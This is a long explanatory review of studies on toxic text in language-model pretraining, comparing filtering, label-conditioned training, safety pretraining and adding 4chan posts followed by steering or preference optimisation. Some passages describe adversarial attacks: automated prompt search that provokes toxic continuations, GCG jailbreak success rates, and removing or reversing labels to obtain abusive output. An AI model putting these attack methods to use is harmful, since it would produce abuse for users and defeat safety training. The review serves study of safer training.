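The amount of training is unlikely to be the reason. The paper gives one training length for all the models of this size, which works out at about 185 billion tokens, so a model with a smaller corpus processed as much text as the others but repeated more of it. After the strictest toxicity filter on C4, each remaining document would have come up about 1.6 times as often. In experiments described in the survey by Wang and colleagues, up to four passes over the same data were only trivially worse than training on fresh text. The filtered model would stay within that limit if training on all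 of C4 took no more than about two passes.

It also mattered a great deal which text the researchers removed. Each of the following cuts took out about a quarter of C4:

| Text removed | Change in question answering |
|---|---|
| Lowest quality (27%) | +1.2 |
| Most toxic (24%) | −2.0 |
| Highest quality (27%) | −3.1 |

So a smaller corpus doesn't always mean a worse model. But this doesn't show that toxic text is valuable because it is toxic. Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than those with low ones, so a toxicity filter also removes a lot of good prose. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), a paper on curating open training data, cites their warning that aggressive filters remove high-quality text. A better control would be a model trained on C4 with the same share of documents removed at random, or with clean documents of equal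 quality removed, but Longpre and colleagues report neither.

### Books, Wikipedia and the open web

Longpre and colleagues grouped the Pile's 22 collections into nine categories and trained nine models, each with a different category left out.

| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Toxic generation | Recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2 | −1.3 | −2.7 |
| OpenWeb | 6.9% | −5.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
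| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −2.1 | −1.9 | −4.8 |
| Academic papers | 12.9% | −1.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Biomedical papers | 14.9% | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Social | 1.2% | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Legal | 9.0% | +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Removing the three sources at the top reduced toxic generation most, but the models also needed these sources most for recognising toxicity and answering questions. The "Social" category is not among them, which is less surprising given that it consists largely of subtitles, chat logs, emails and parliamentary proceedings.

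Books had the most profane, toxic and sexual content of any category, but they also had high quality scores. A novel can be carefully edited and still contain threats, slurs and sex scenes. The toxic documents in the Pile were 3.5 times as long as the average document, which is consistent with many of them being books. Wikipedia had the highest quality scores and about half the average level of profanity. Removing books lowered toxic generation while removing Wikipedia raised it, even though the two sources had similar quality scores.

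This may help explain the odd result with the quality filters. Both books and Wikipedia count as good text for the classifier, so a quality filter could keep strong language along with encyclopaedic prose. An inverse filter removes the encyclopaedic prose, much as leaving out Wikipedia does. This explanation is speculative, though, because Longpre and colleagues found little difference in average toxicity between high-quality and low-quality documents.

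The figures for individual sources are also uncertain. The effects of Books, OpenWeb and Wikipedia are all between 4% and 6%, while the two lists of results for unfiltered C4 differ by about 4.5% on the same combined measure. Most of the fall after removing Books comes from the identity prompts, where the share of toxic continuations went from 4.6% (±0.7 points) to 4.0% (±0.8 points), and these ranges overlap.

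OpenWeb consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, and the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts come from similar pages. A model trained without OpenWeb was therefore trained on less text like the test prompts. Removing OpenWeb might reduce toxicity less on prompts from other sources.

The Wikipedia result is also suspiciously large. If Wikipedia makes up 2.1% of the Pile and is half as toxic as the average, removing it raises the average toxicity of the remaining text by only about 1%. A 4.2% rise in toxic generation would mean that Wikipedia reduces a model's toxicity far more than its share of the data suggests, or that much of the rise is noise.

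Some separate evidence suggests that models associate Wikipedia with milder language. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that placing Wikipedia's web address before the text lowered the average toxicity score, even for a model with ordinary pretraining. The scores came from running Detoxify on 4,096 texts sampled from each model. This shows that the apparent source of a text affects how a model continues it, but not what would happen if Wikipedia were missing from the training data.

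### Single runs and later evidence

Longpre and colleagues trained only one model for each condition because of the cost. Their margins of error for the identity prompts cover the randomness in sampling continuations, but not the variation from retraining the same model with a different random seed. The toxicity filter results are still more reliable than the other results, because toxic generation fell steadily over most of the thresholds in two different corpora. Small differences between neighbouring thresholds or sources are much less reliable.

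Later experiments support the finding about toxic generation. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that base models became steadily more toxic as researchers added text from the forum 4chan to a clean corpus, and that the models' internal representations of toxicity became easier to read. There is less evidence that filtering weakens recognition of toxicity. Welbl and colleagues saw a small loss in 2021, and Stranisci and Hardmeier were still citing the 2023 experiments as evidence of this effect in 2025.

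The results for quality filters may be the most dated, since many developers have replaced the word-based classifier. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) describes the newer method, in which a large language model rates documents from 0 to 5 for educational value and a smaller model learns to copy the ratings. Such a classifier might select fewer novels, and so have a different effect on toxicity. It is still a proxy, and the paper warns that malicious authors could exploit its weaknesses to get their writing into training data.

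One response is to judge text on several attributes rather than a single score. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, sorted web pages by toxicity, quality, type of speech and subject, and used them together to refine a pretraining set. A developer could then treat a violent novel differently from an abusive forum thread, even if both had the same toxicity score.

Longpre and colleagues went further, suggesting that developers should prioritize toxicity recognition over reducing toxic generation during pretraining, because other methods can restrain the output later. But their experiments measured toxic generation only in base models, so they can't show whether those methods would work as well on a model trained on more toxic text as on one trained on less.

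## The case for keeping toxic text but labelling it

Developers can keep toxic text in a training corpus and label it, so that the model learns what such text is like without learning to write it by default. The label can be a special token, a sentence of instructions or a web address. When the model is used, a program puts the label for acceptable text before the prompt, and the model continues with the kind of text it has learned to associate with that label.

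Korbak and colleagues argued in 2023 that human preferences should shape pretraining, but that undesirable text should be labelled and kept in the data. They thought that removing all of it would reduce a model's ability too much, and cited the DeepMind experiments with strict thresholds. They also expected less varied data to make a model less robust and more biased.

### Five alternatives to ordinary training

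To compare ways of doing this, they trained 124-million-parameter models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile. They split the documents into sentences and scored each one with Detoxify, which was trained on short comments and so suits sentences better than long documents. The reward R for each sentence was the negative of its toxicity score, so a sentence scoring 0.9 had a reward of −0.9 and a harmless one had a reward close to 0.

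Ordinary pretraining ignores these rewards. It maximises log π(x), where π(x) is the probability that the model gives to document x.

Filtering maximises the same quantity, but only over documents whose average reward is above a threshold t. The researchers discarded the other documents and repeated the ones they kept until the model had processed the usual number of tokens.

Conditional training puts a marker before every sentence. The marker cᵢ is "good" if the reward of sentence xᵢ is at least t, and "bad" otherwise. Training maximises the log-probability of the whole sequence, including the markers:

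log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

Unlikelihood training treats good sentences in the ordinary way but pushes down the probability of every token in a bad one. It maximises

Σ log π(xᵢ | earlier text) + α Σ log(1 − π(token | earlier text)),

where the first sum covers the good sentences, the second covers the tokens of the bad sentences, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

The last two methods come from reinforcement learning. Reward-weighted regression trains on every sentence but gives toxic ones less weight:

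Σ log π(xᵢ | earlier text) · exp(R(xᵢ)/β)

The smaller β is, the faster the weight falls as toxicity rises.

Advantage-weighted regression compares each reward with an expectation. At every token, an extra part of the model outputs V, its estimate of the sentence's reward. The weight then depends on how far the real reward exceeds the estimate:

α Σ log π(token | earlier text) · exp((R − V)/β) − (1 − α) Σ (V − R)²

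The second term trains the model to estimate rewards accurately, and α here sets the balance between the two terms.

If an insult follows a certain opening 2 times in 100 in the training data, an ordinary model learns to write it 2% of the time. With reward-weighted regression and β = 1, the value used for toxicity, an insult with a toxicity score of 0.9 has a weight of exp(−0.9), or about 0.41. Training loss is then lowest when the model gives the insult a probability of 0.02 × 0.41 / (0.02 × 0.41 + 0.98), or about 0.8%. Even a sentence with the maximum score keeps a weight of 0.37, so the model still learns to imitate it.

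Advantage-weighted regression can be weaker still. If the conversation is already hostile and the model estimates a reward of −0.8, the insult's weight is exp(−0.1), or 0.90, so it counts almost as much as harmless text.

Unlikelihood training pushes the probability of the insult towards zero, while conditional training makes it depend on whether the preceding marker is good or bad. If 30 of the 100 continuations are bad, including both that contain the insult, the model learns to give the insult a probability of 0 after a good marker and 2/30, or 6.7%, after a bad one.

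### One document, token by token

Take a document that reads "The bus left. You idiot!" and suppose that Detoxify gives its sentences scores of 0.0004 and 0.97. Conditional training puts a good marker before the first and a bad marker before the second. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the model has nine predictions to make:

| Step | Token to predict | What the model learns to estimate |
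|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good marker | How often a document opens with a good sentence |
| 2 | The | How good sentences begin |
| 3 | bus | What follows "The" in a good sentence |
| 4 | left | What follows "The bus" in a good sentence |
| 5 | . | Whether the good sentence ends here |
| 6 | Bad marker | How often a bad sentence comes next |
| 7 | You | How bad sentences begin after this one |
| 8 | idiot | What follows "You" in a bad sentence |
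| 9 | ! | How the bad sentence ends |

Step 8 makes "idiot" more probable after a bad marker, but nothing in the document directly makes it more probable after a good one. The model still learns about the insult, including how people use it and what tends to come before it.

The model also learns to predict the markers, so it could produce a bad marker and follow it with an insult. To prevent this, Korbak and colleagues supplied one good marker at the start of each sample and set the probability of both markers to zero. They also left 1% of the training sentences unmarked, which slightly improved the model's predictions of ordinary text.

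The word "bad" is misleading here because it could apply to a sentence with a toxicity score far below 0.5, the threshold most studies use. The threshold in the toxicity experiment was 0.00056, apparently expressed as a toxicity score, since the rewards were never positive. The bad marker therefore covers everything except text that is more or less plainly harmless, which gets the good marker.

### Results for toxicity

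The researchers drew 4,096 samples from each model without a prompt and scored them with Detoxify, the same classifier that had scored the training text. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the model with conditional training, about 13 times lower. Filtering and unlikelihood training also greatly reduced toxicity, while the two weighted regressions reduced it only slightly. Under both conditional training and filtering, scores were still falling when training ended.

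To measure general ability, the researchers compared each model's predictions with those of GPT-3. They had GPT-3 write 4,096 texts of up to 64 tokens and calculated the average of

log(p(x)/π(x)),

where p(x) and π(x) are the probabilities that GPT-3 and the small model give to text x. This average estimates the KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. Of the five alternatives, conditional training had both the lowest toxicity and the lowest KL divergence. The measure is somewhat unfair to all five, because GPT-3 had ordinary pretraining and a model loses marks for giving a low probability to any toxic text that GPT-3 wrote.

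On LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts a passage's last word, conditional training did slightly better than ordinary training. The other methods did worse, and unlikelihood training did very badly. One likely reason is that its penalty applies to every token in a sentence labelled toxic, including common words such as "the" and "you". With a threshold of 0.00078, many of the sentences labelled toxic would have been inoffensive.

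The researchers also fine-tuned each toxicity model on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. They did the same with a second group of models, which they had trained to avoid revealing personal data.

| Training method | Average GLUE score, toxicity models | Average GLUE score, personal data models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
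| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training lowered the toxicity model's score by less than a point. The model scored only 0.4 points higher than the one trained on filtered data, which is less than the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs, so these scores are weak evidence for labelling toxic text instead of deleting it. The LAMBADA result and the KL divergence are stronger evidence.

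The very low score for reward-weighted regression may have little to do with toxicity. A model of the same design with no pretraining scored 53.4. The researchers trained both weighted toxicity models with a batch size of 1,024 and the others with a batch size of 64, so the weighted models had about one-sixteenth as many parameter updates from the same amount of text. In the personal data experiment, every method used a batch size of 64, and the weighted methods did much better.

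### Prompts chosen to provoke the model

Scores for unprompted samples are a poor guide to how a model behaves when somebody is trying to provoke it. Korbak and colleagues automated such an attack with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions. They started with difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and generated 512 continuations of each. They then picked four prompts, favouring those with the most toxic continuations, and asked InstructGPT to write 20 more like them. A prompt whose continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.5 was about 55 times as likely to be picked as one averaging 0.1. They repeated the process for ten rounds and ran the whole attack ten times on each model.

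The worst prompt listed for the ordinary model produced continuations with an average toxicity score of 0.96. The worst for conditional training averaged 0.16, and the worst for unlikelihood training only 0.008. Unlikelihood training was the most resistant by far, but its poor result on LAMBADA makes it an unattractive choice. A continuation can also get a low toxicity score without making sense.

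None of the methods stopped the attack. Every model's average score rose from round to round, with no clear sign of levelling off after ten rounds, so a more persistent attacker would probably have found worse prompts. Conditional training has a particular weakness here because the good marker came before the attacker's prompt. In training, an abusive sentence would always have had a bad marker unless it was among the 1% left unmarked, so the model had hardly ever seen a good marker followed by abuse.

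### What did not carry over to other tasks

The researchers ran the same comparison on two other kinds of unwanted text: personal data, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. In all three tasks, no other method beat conditional training on both unwanted output and KL divergence. Each of the other methods was beaten on both by a single rival in at least one task.

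The other rankings changed a lot between tasks. Unlikelihood training resisted attack best on toxicity but worst on personal data. Filtering did well on toxicity without losing much ability, but it lost more ability than any other method on the other two tasks. A developer could not have chosen the best method for code from the toxicity results. Filtering reduced code style violations more than conditional training did, and it was the only alternative to match ordinary training on the share of problems solved within 100 attempts, one measure of whether the code worked.

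### Labels in plain English

A model with 124 million parameters is tiny, and 3.32 billion tokens is very little text. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea at NVIDIA on models with up to 8.3 billion parameters, 67 times as many. Their longer training runs used about 300 billion tokens (150 million samples of 2,000 tokens each).

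They scored every sample with Perspective API and tried labelling samples with either a line of metadata reading "toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5", or an instruction in English, such as "This is a non-toxic post". In the instruction version, they labelled 90% of the samples that scored 0.5 or more and 90% of those below 0.1. The labelled samples made up about 35% of the data.

They also trained a model on filtered data, in which non-toxic samples replaced the 4.14% that scored 0.5 or more. This keeps the amount of data constant, which many filtering experiments do not do. The table gives the probability of toxicity on the full RealToxicityPrompts set, with 25 continuations per prompt.

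| Model size | Ordinary | Filtered | Trained with instructions, none at generation | Trained with instructions, non-toxic instruction at generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 8.3 billion | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Labelling reduced the probability of toxicity by 60% to 70% when the instruction was supplied, compared with 16% to 20% for filtering. The reduction was largest in the largest model, so the method doesn't appear to be limited to very small models. Average accuracy on five ordinary language tests changed by about 1% or less in these models.

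The comparison lacks an important control because Prabhumoye and colleagues report no result for the ordinary model with the same instruction in front of the prompt. A base model trained on plenty of English might write more politely after "This is a non-toxic post" without any special training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* reports a similar effect from putting Wikipedia's web address before an ordinary model's prompt. Some of the 60% to 70% may therefore come from the wording of the prompt.

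The filter was also mild. Lowering its threshold to somewhere below 0.4 reduced a 357-million-parameter model's toxicity from 0.36 to 0.23, still well above the 0.15 that the instructions achieved on the same amount of data.

Prabhumoye and colleagues also wanted to show that labelled models remained good at recognising offensive text. They gave each model 32 examples and asked it to classify more. Most of the smaller models had an AUC between 50 and 57, little better than guessing, so their results are weak evidence about what labelling preserves. Among the 8.3-billion-parameter models, the ordinary one scored 54.7, the filtered one 61.0 and the labelled one 61.7, so neither filtering nor labelling harmed recognition at that size.

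Labelling more of the data helped small models more than large ones. When 3.8% of the data carried the non-toxic instruction, the probability of toxicity was 0.25 for the 357-million-parameter model and 0.18 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. When 31% of the data carried it, the probability was 0.14 for both. A developer with a larger model might therefore get most of the benefit by labelling a small part of the corpus.

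Google seems to have used a similar method for PaLM 2, its main language model in 2023. Korbak and colleagues note that PaLM 2's developers got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens, which act as labels, to only a fraction of the pretraining data. According to *Dolma* (2024), the paper on the open corpus of that name, Google used Perspective API to identify the toxic text but did not describe the threshold or the control tokens in enough detail for anyone to reproduce the method. PaLM 2 is evidence that a large developer thought labels were worth using in a commercial model, but it does not show how much they would help another developer.

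### When the label is missing

All of these methods need someone to supply the right label. Without one, a well-trained model should behave much like an ordinary model, because it has learned how often each kind of text occurs. In the earlier example, 70% of continuations are good and never contain the insult, while 30% are bad and contain it 6.7% of the time. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 6.7%, or about 2%, the same as without labelling.

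In experiments by Prabhumoye and colleagues, models trained on labelled text were only 5% to 13% less likely than ordinary models to produce a toxic continuation when the prompt lacked the instruction. Filtering did better at every model size. These results suggest that deleting toxic text is the better choice if a developer cannot be sure the instruction will be present.

A company that runs its own chatbot can add the label to every request without users seeing it. But people who download a model can leave the label out or use the opposite one, and Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that their toxic label would make the model write toxic text. A label that works well for the developer will also work well for someone who wants abusive text.

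Labels also depend on the classifier that assigns them. Labelling has an advantage over filtering because it keeps African-American English and text about minorities in the corpus, so the model can learn from them. But if the classifier often mistakes the dialect for toxicity, the model will learn to avoid the dialect when given the non-toxic label. The exclusion that Welbl and colleagues measured in filtered models could then recur when the model generates text, even though the excluded text was in its training data.

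One partial remedy is to stop using labels towards the end of training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* describes models that saw each document's web address for the first 90% of training and plain documents for the last 10%. When tested without addresses, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that had seen them throughout training averaged 50.3% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without them. Switching to plain documents for the last 10% raised the average to 56.7%.

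The address still influenced the model after this final stage. Adding Wikipedia's address reduced its toxicity more than it reduced an ordinary model's. Putting the address of the forum 4chan before the question also lowered accuracy on four sets of questions, by between 0.6 and 2.9 points. The final stage fixes the model's poor performance without a label, but it gives no reason to expect the model to be less toxic when no label is given, because training on documents without addresses teaches it to imitate whatever they contain.

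Labels may also make a model worse at identifying what kind of text it is reading. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this on artificial languages whose hidden rules were known. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring those rules from a short prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer. Labels give a model information during training that it would otherwise have to infer from early clues in the text. If the same is true of toxicity, a model trained with labels but used without them might be slow to recognise that a conversation is turning abusive, though results from artificial languages alone can't establish this.

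### Rewriting harmful text as well as tagging it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined filtering, rewriting and labelling to train models with 1.7 billion parameters. They targeted harms beyond toxicity, including fraud, hacking and physical harm. They rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5 with two classifiers and kept the higher rating, accepting more false alarms to catch more harmful text. One language model they tried and rejected as a rater had given a 4 to an article about home-made automatic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

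They treated the text differently according to its rating:

- They had a language model rewrite text rated 1 to 3 with explanations and context. A page from an online image gallery, showing a 1920 postcard of a lynching, became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child.
- They turned text rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses. They then rewrote those dialogues as educational articles about why the requests were wrong.
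- They inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe text, in numbers equal to 5% of its length. A passage of 1,000 tokens would contain about 50 tags.

Unlike a good marker, which is supplied at the start, the warning tag is used throughout generation. At each step, the generating program considers several possible continuations and checks how probable the tag would be as the next token after each one. It discards the half for which the tag is most probable and continues with the most likely of the rest. Users don't have to supply anything, but the program has to use this search, and anyone with a copy of the model could switch to ordinary sampling.

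Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. This differs from a toxicity score because a model can explain how to commit fraud in polite language. They tested base models, which had not yet been post-trained, on harmful requests reworded as text to complete. The ordinary model complied with 44% of the requests and the safety-pretrained model with 11%.

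They then post-trained all the models on data that included refusals, after which every model had a rate near zero. The differences came back when they fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems. The table shows the rates after this fine-tuning, as the researchers added one change at a time.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
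| Text rated 0, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus educational articles | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags | About 8% |

Filtering alone made the models slightly worse on this test. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The result supports keeping the subject matter in the data, although a five-point difference between two training runs isn't strong evidence. It is also consistent with the finding that filtered base models write less toxic text, because this test measures whether a model's refusals survive further training.

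The tags produced the largest single drop, about 12 points. The paper attributes the largest gain from the data itself to the educational articles, but in its figures they lowered the rate by only 5.1 points, compared with 10.2 for the rewritten text and 8.5 for the refusals. Average accuracy on nine standard tests barely changed, from 42.8% with the original text to 42.9% with all the rewritten material.

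Maini and colleagues also argue that tags have to be present from pretraining onwards. A model with ordinary pretraining that was given tags only in post-training had an attack success rate of about 30%, compared with 8% for the model trained with tags from the start. But the model with the 8% rate had apparently also been trained on the rewritten text, refusals and articles, which had already lowered the rate to 20% without any tags. Much of the gap may therefore come from that other data rather than from the timing of the tags.

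## The case for adding toxic text and correcting the model afterwards

Developers can also add toxic text to the training data, accept a more toxic base model and correct it afterwards. Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard University proposed this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They argued that developers should judge training data by how the model behaves after correction, because few people use a base model directly. They predicted that a model trained on more toxic text would be easier to correct, at least up to a point.

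Earlier research had suggested that post-training only bypasses the mechanism by which a model writes toxic text, rather than removing it. Li and colleagues reasoned that if developers can't make a model forget toxicity, they might as well teach it the concept properly. Longpre and colleagues had already found that models trained on more toxic text were better at recognising it.

### Why more toxic text might make correction easier

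As a language model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of possible activations, so that the further a text's activations lie along the toxicity direction, the more toxic the text is. A model has more concepts to represent than its activations have dimensions, so some directions have to overlap.

Steering shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction while it generates text. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for a harmless concept, steering away from toxicity also suppresses the harmless concept. Suppose t and s are these two directions, both of length 1. Steering replaces the activations h with h − αt, where α is the strength, and this reduces their component along s by α(t · s). Removing one unit of toxicity therefore removes 0.8 units of the harmless concept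 if t · s is 0.8, but only 0.2 units if t · s is 0.2.

Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. The formula uses the absolute value because two opposite directions interfere with each other as much as two similar ones. The hypothesis is that a concept rarely seen in training has a direction close to those of other concepts, and that more examples give it a more separate one.

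They first tested this on an artificial model with only four dimensions. Its training data came from three random processes with four features each, so the model had to fit 12 directions into four dimensions. No arrangement can bring the largest overlap below √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)), or about 0.43. In practice, the average entanglement was about 0.8. When one process supplied much less data than the others, its features were more entangled than average. As the researchers increased its data, the entanglement fell sharply towards the average.

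### Adding 4chan posts to a clean corpus

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. Every version was trained on the same amount of text from C4, a filtered web corpus, and posts from the forum 4chan made up between 0% and 25% of the data, in steps of 5 percentage points. Each model's training data therefore totaled between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models with different random seeds for each share of 4chan data.

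They treated C4 as clean and 4chan as toxic, although C4 contains a little toxic text and some 4chan posts are harmless. A "10% toxic" model is therefore one whose training text was 10% 4chan.

The added posts had little effect on general ability. Average accuracy on eight standard tests was 51% or 52% at every share of 4chan text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 31.2% with none to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. Guessing would score 25%, so none of these models knew much about the subjects.

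The researchers then looked for a clearer representation of toxicity inside the models. They gave each model 8,960 statements from ToxiGen and recorded the activations of its 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. For each head, they trained a probe, a linear classifier, to tell toxic statements from benign ones. Average accuracy was only about 0.9 percentage points higher in the 25% model than in the clean one, but the 25% model also had more heads with especially high accuracy, which are the ones that matter for steering.

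Li and colleagues steered the models by shifting the activations of the top 30 heads away from toxicity at one of three strengths. The models continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective API rated the continuations. Steering can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the researchers measured each model's loss on a sample of web pages.

### Results after steering

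The table compares the clean model with the 10% model. Toxicity is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
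| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the clean one on both benchmarks. With weak steering, it was less toxic on both, and its ToxiGen score was less than half the clean model's. The steered models' ToxiGen scores fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%, then rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

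The best share of toxic text is specific to these models, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own by experiment. They chose 10% for the detailed comparison after seeing that it gave the best result on ToxiGen, so the comparison may slightly overstate the method's benefit.

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength can be misleading, because strong steering raised the clean model's loss by 0.28 and the 10% model's by 0.61. The 10% model's lowest ToxiGen score, 2.6, therefore came with an 84% increase in perplexity, which a developer would probably not accept.

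Comparing the models at similar loss is fairer. With weak steering, their losses are 2.63 and 2.65, and the 10% model is less toxic on both benchmarks. Among settings that reduce toxicity more, the closest match is between the clean model with strong steering (loss 2.88) and the 10% model with medium steering (2.85). The 10% model is still much less toxic on ToxiGen, scoring 8.2 against 19.8, but it scores 14.3 on RealToxicityPrompts against the clean model's 13.3. Interpolating between the clean model's medium and strong settings gives a RealToxicityPrompts score of about 14.7 at a loss of 2.85, so the models are effectively tied on that benchmark.

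ToxiGen may favour this method. The 4chan posts came from the forum's "politically incorrect" board, where abuse of ethnic and religious groups is common, and ToxiGen covers attacks on such groups. The researchers also trained the probes on ToxiGen statements. If they used those probes to choose the heads and directions for steering, as seems likely, they partly fitted the correction to the benchmark. RealToxicityPrompts would then be the more independent test, and the method has an advantage on it only with milder steering.

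### Prompting, fine-tuning and preference optimisation

Commercial products rarely use steering, so it matters whether the benefit extends to other corrections. The simplest one Li and colleagues tried was a prompt asking for respectful and unbiased output. It lowered the 10% model's scores to 29.1 on ToxiGen and 24.8 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 32.1 and 31.0 for the clean model given the same prompt. Both models had a loss of 2.62, so the 10% model achieved its lower scores without predicting text less accurately than the clean model.

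They also tested supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Share of 4chan text | Fine-tuning: ToxiGen | Fine-tuning: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
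| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

Before fine-tuning, the 10% model was 8 points more toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen and 15 points more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Fine-tuning brought all the models to nearly the same toxicity, with the 10% model slightly below the clean one.

The DPO results support adding toxic text more strongly than the steering results do. After DPO, the 10% model did much better than the clean one on both benchmarks, with almost the same loss (2.73 against 2.71). Surprisingly, DPO more than halved the 10% model's toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts but barely changed the clean model's. The preference data came from UltraFeedback, a general collection of rated answers not designed to reduce toxicity. It isn't obvious why this data would affect the two models so differently, so this result most needs repeating.

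Li and colleagues also compared their method with the two kinds of label that Prabhumoye and colleagues had proposed. The labelled models scored 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen, not far behind the 10% model with weak steering. On RealToxicityPrompts they scored 28.3 and 30.1, close to the unlabelled clean model's 31.2. Prabhumoye and colleagues had reported much larger reductions on that benchmark, using a different metric. If Li and colleagues trained the labelled models on C4 alone, there were very few toxic examples to label, and the comparison would be unfair to labelling.

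A final test used GCG, an automated attack that searches for character strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on about 80% of 200 requests for both models. Strong steering reduced this to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model. With only 200 requests, chance could easily produce the gap between the models. Strong steering also damaged the 10% model more, so it may have complied less often simply because it wrote less coherently.

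### What the experiment leaves open

The models were small and their training was short. A model with 1 billion parameters has less room for separate directions than a larger one, so the benefit of extra toxic text might shrink as models grow. All the toxic text came from one forum with its own slang and usual targets, so text from other sources might have a different effect.

The models with more 4chan text were also trained on more data in total. The 10% model was trained on roughly 2 billion more tokens than the clean one, and Li and colleagues report a comparison with equal numbers of tokens only for MMLU. A better control would be a model trained on the same amount of extra text from C4. But extra training is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because before correction the 10% model was slightly worse than the clean one at predicting ordinary web pages.

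The experiment's baseline, C4, contains much less toxic text than some other web corpora, such as the one used to train GPT-2. A developer with a corpus like GPT-2's may already have much of the benefit of adding toxic text. The experiment is therefore a better argument against very strict filtering than for adding 4chan posts to an ordinary web corpus.

### Whether clearer representations are the reason

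Research on steering supports the general idea behind the hypothesis. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 families of concepts and compared how well steering worked with how easily a linear method could read the concept from the model's activations. According to the paper, no form of steering can work on a concept that the model does not yet represent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked better when different pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. Neither paper tested whether adding training text on a concept makes it easier to steer.

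The evidence that this happened in OLMo-1B is less direct. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the artificial model. In OLMo-1B, they measured probe accuracy, which shows how well activations separate toxic from benign text. A concept can be easy to detect and still overlap with others, so high probe accuracy doesn't rule out side effects from steering.

Two of the paper's results also fit the hypothesis poorly. First, the models kept getting better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan text rose, but the benefit after steering peaked at 10%. Past that point, the base model's growing toxicity may have outweighed any improvement in its representation. Second, medium and strong steering raised the 10% model's loss about twice as much as the clean model's. If the toxicity direction overlapped less with other concepts in the 10% model, the same shift should have done less harm.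 However, the same steering setting may have produced a larger shift in that model.

Toxicity may also be too complicated for a single direction to capture. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that trains a model until a second network can no longer tell toxic from non-toxic text using the model's activations. The toxicity of the smallest GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.51 to 0.24 when the second network was linear and to 0.19 when it was nonlinear, which suggests that the linear version had missed part of the concept.

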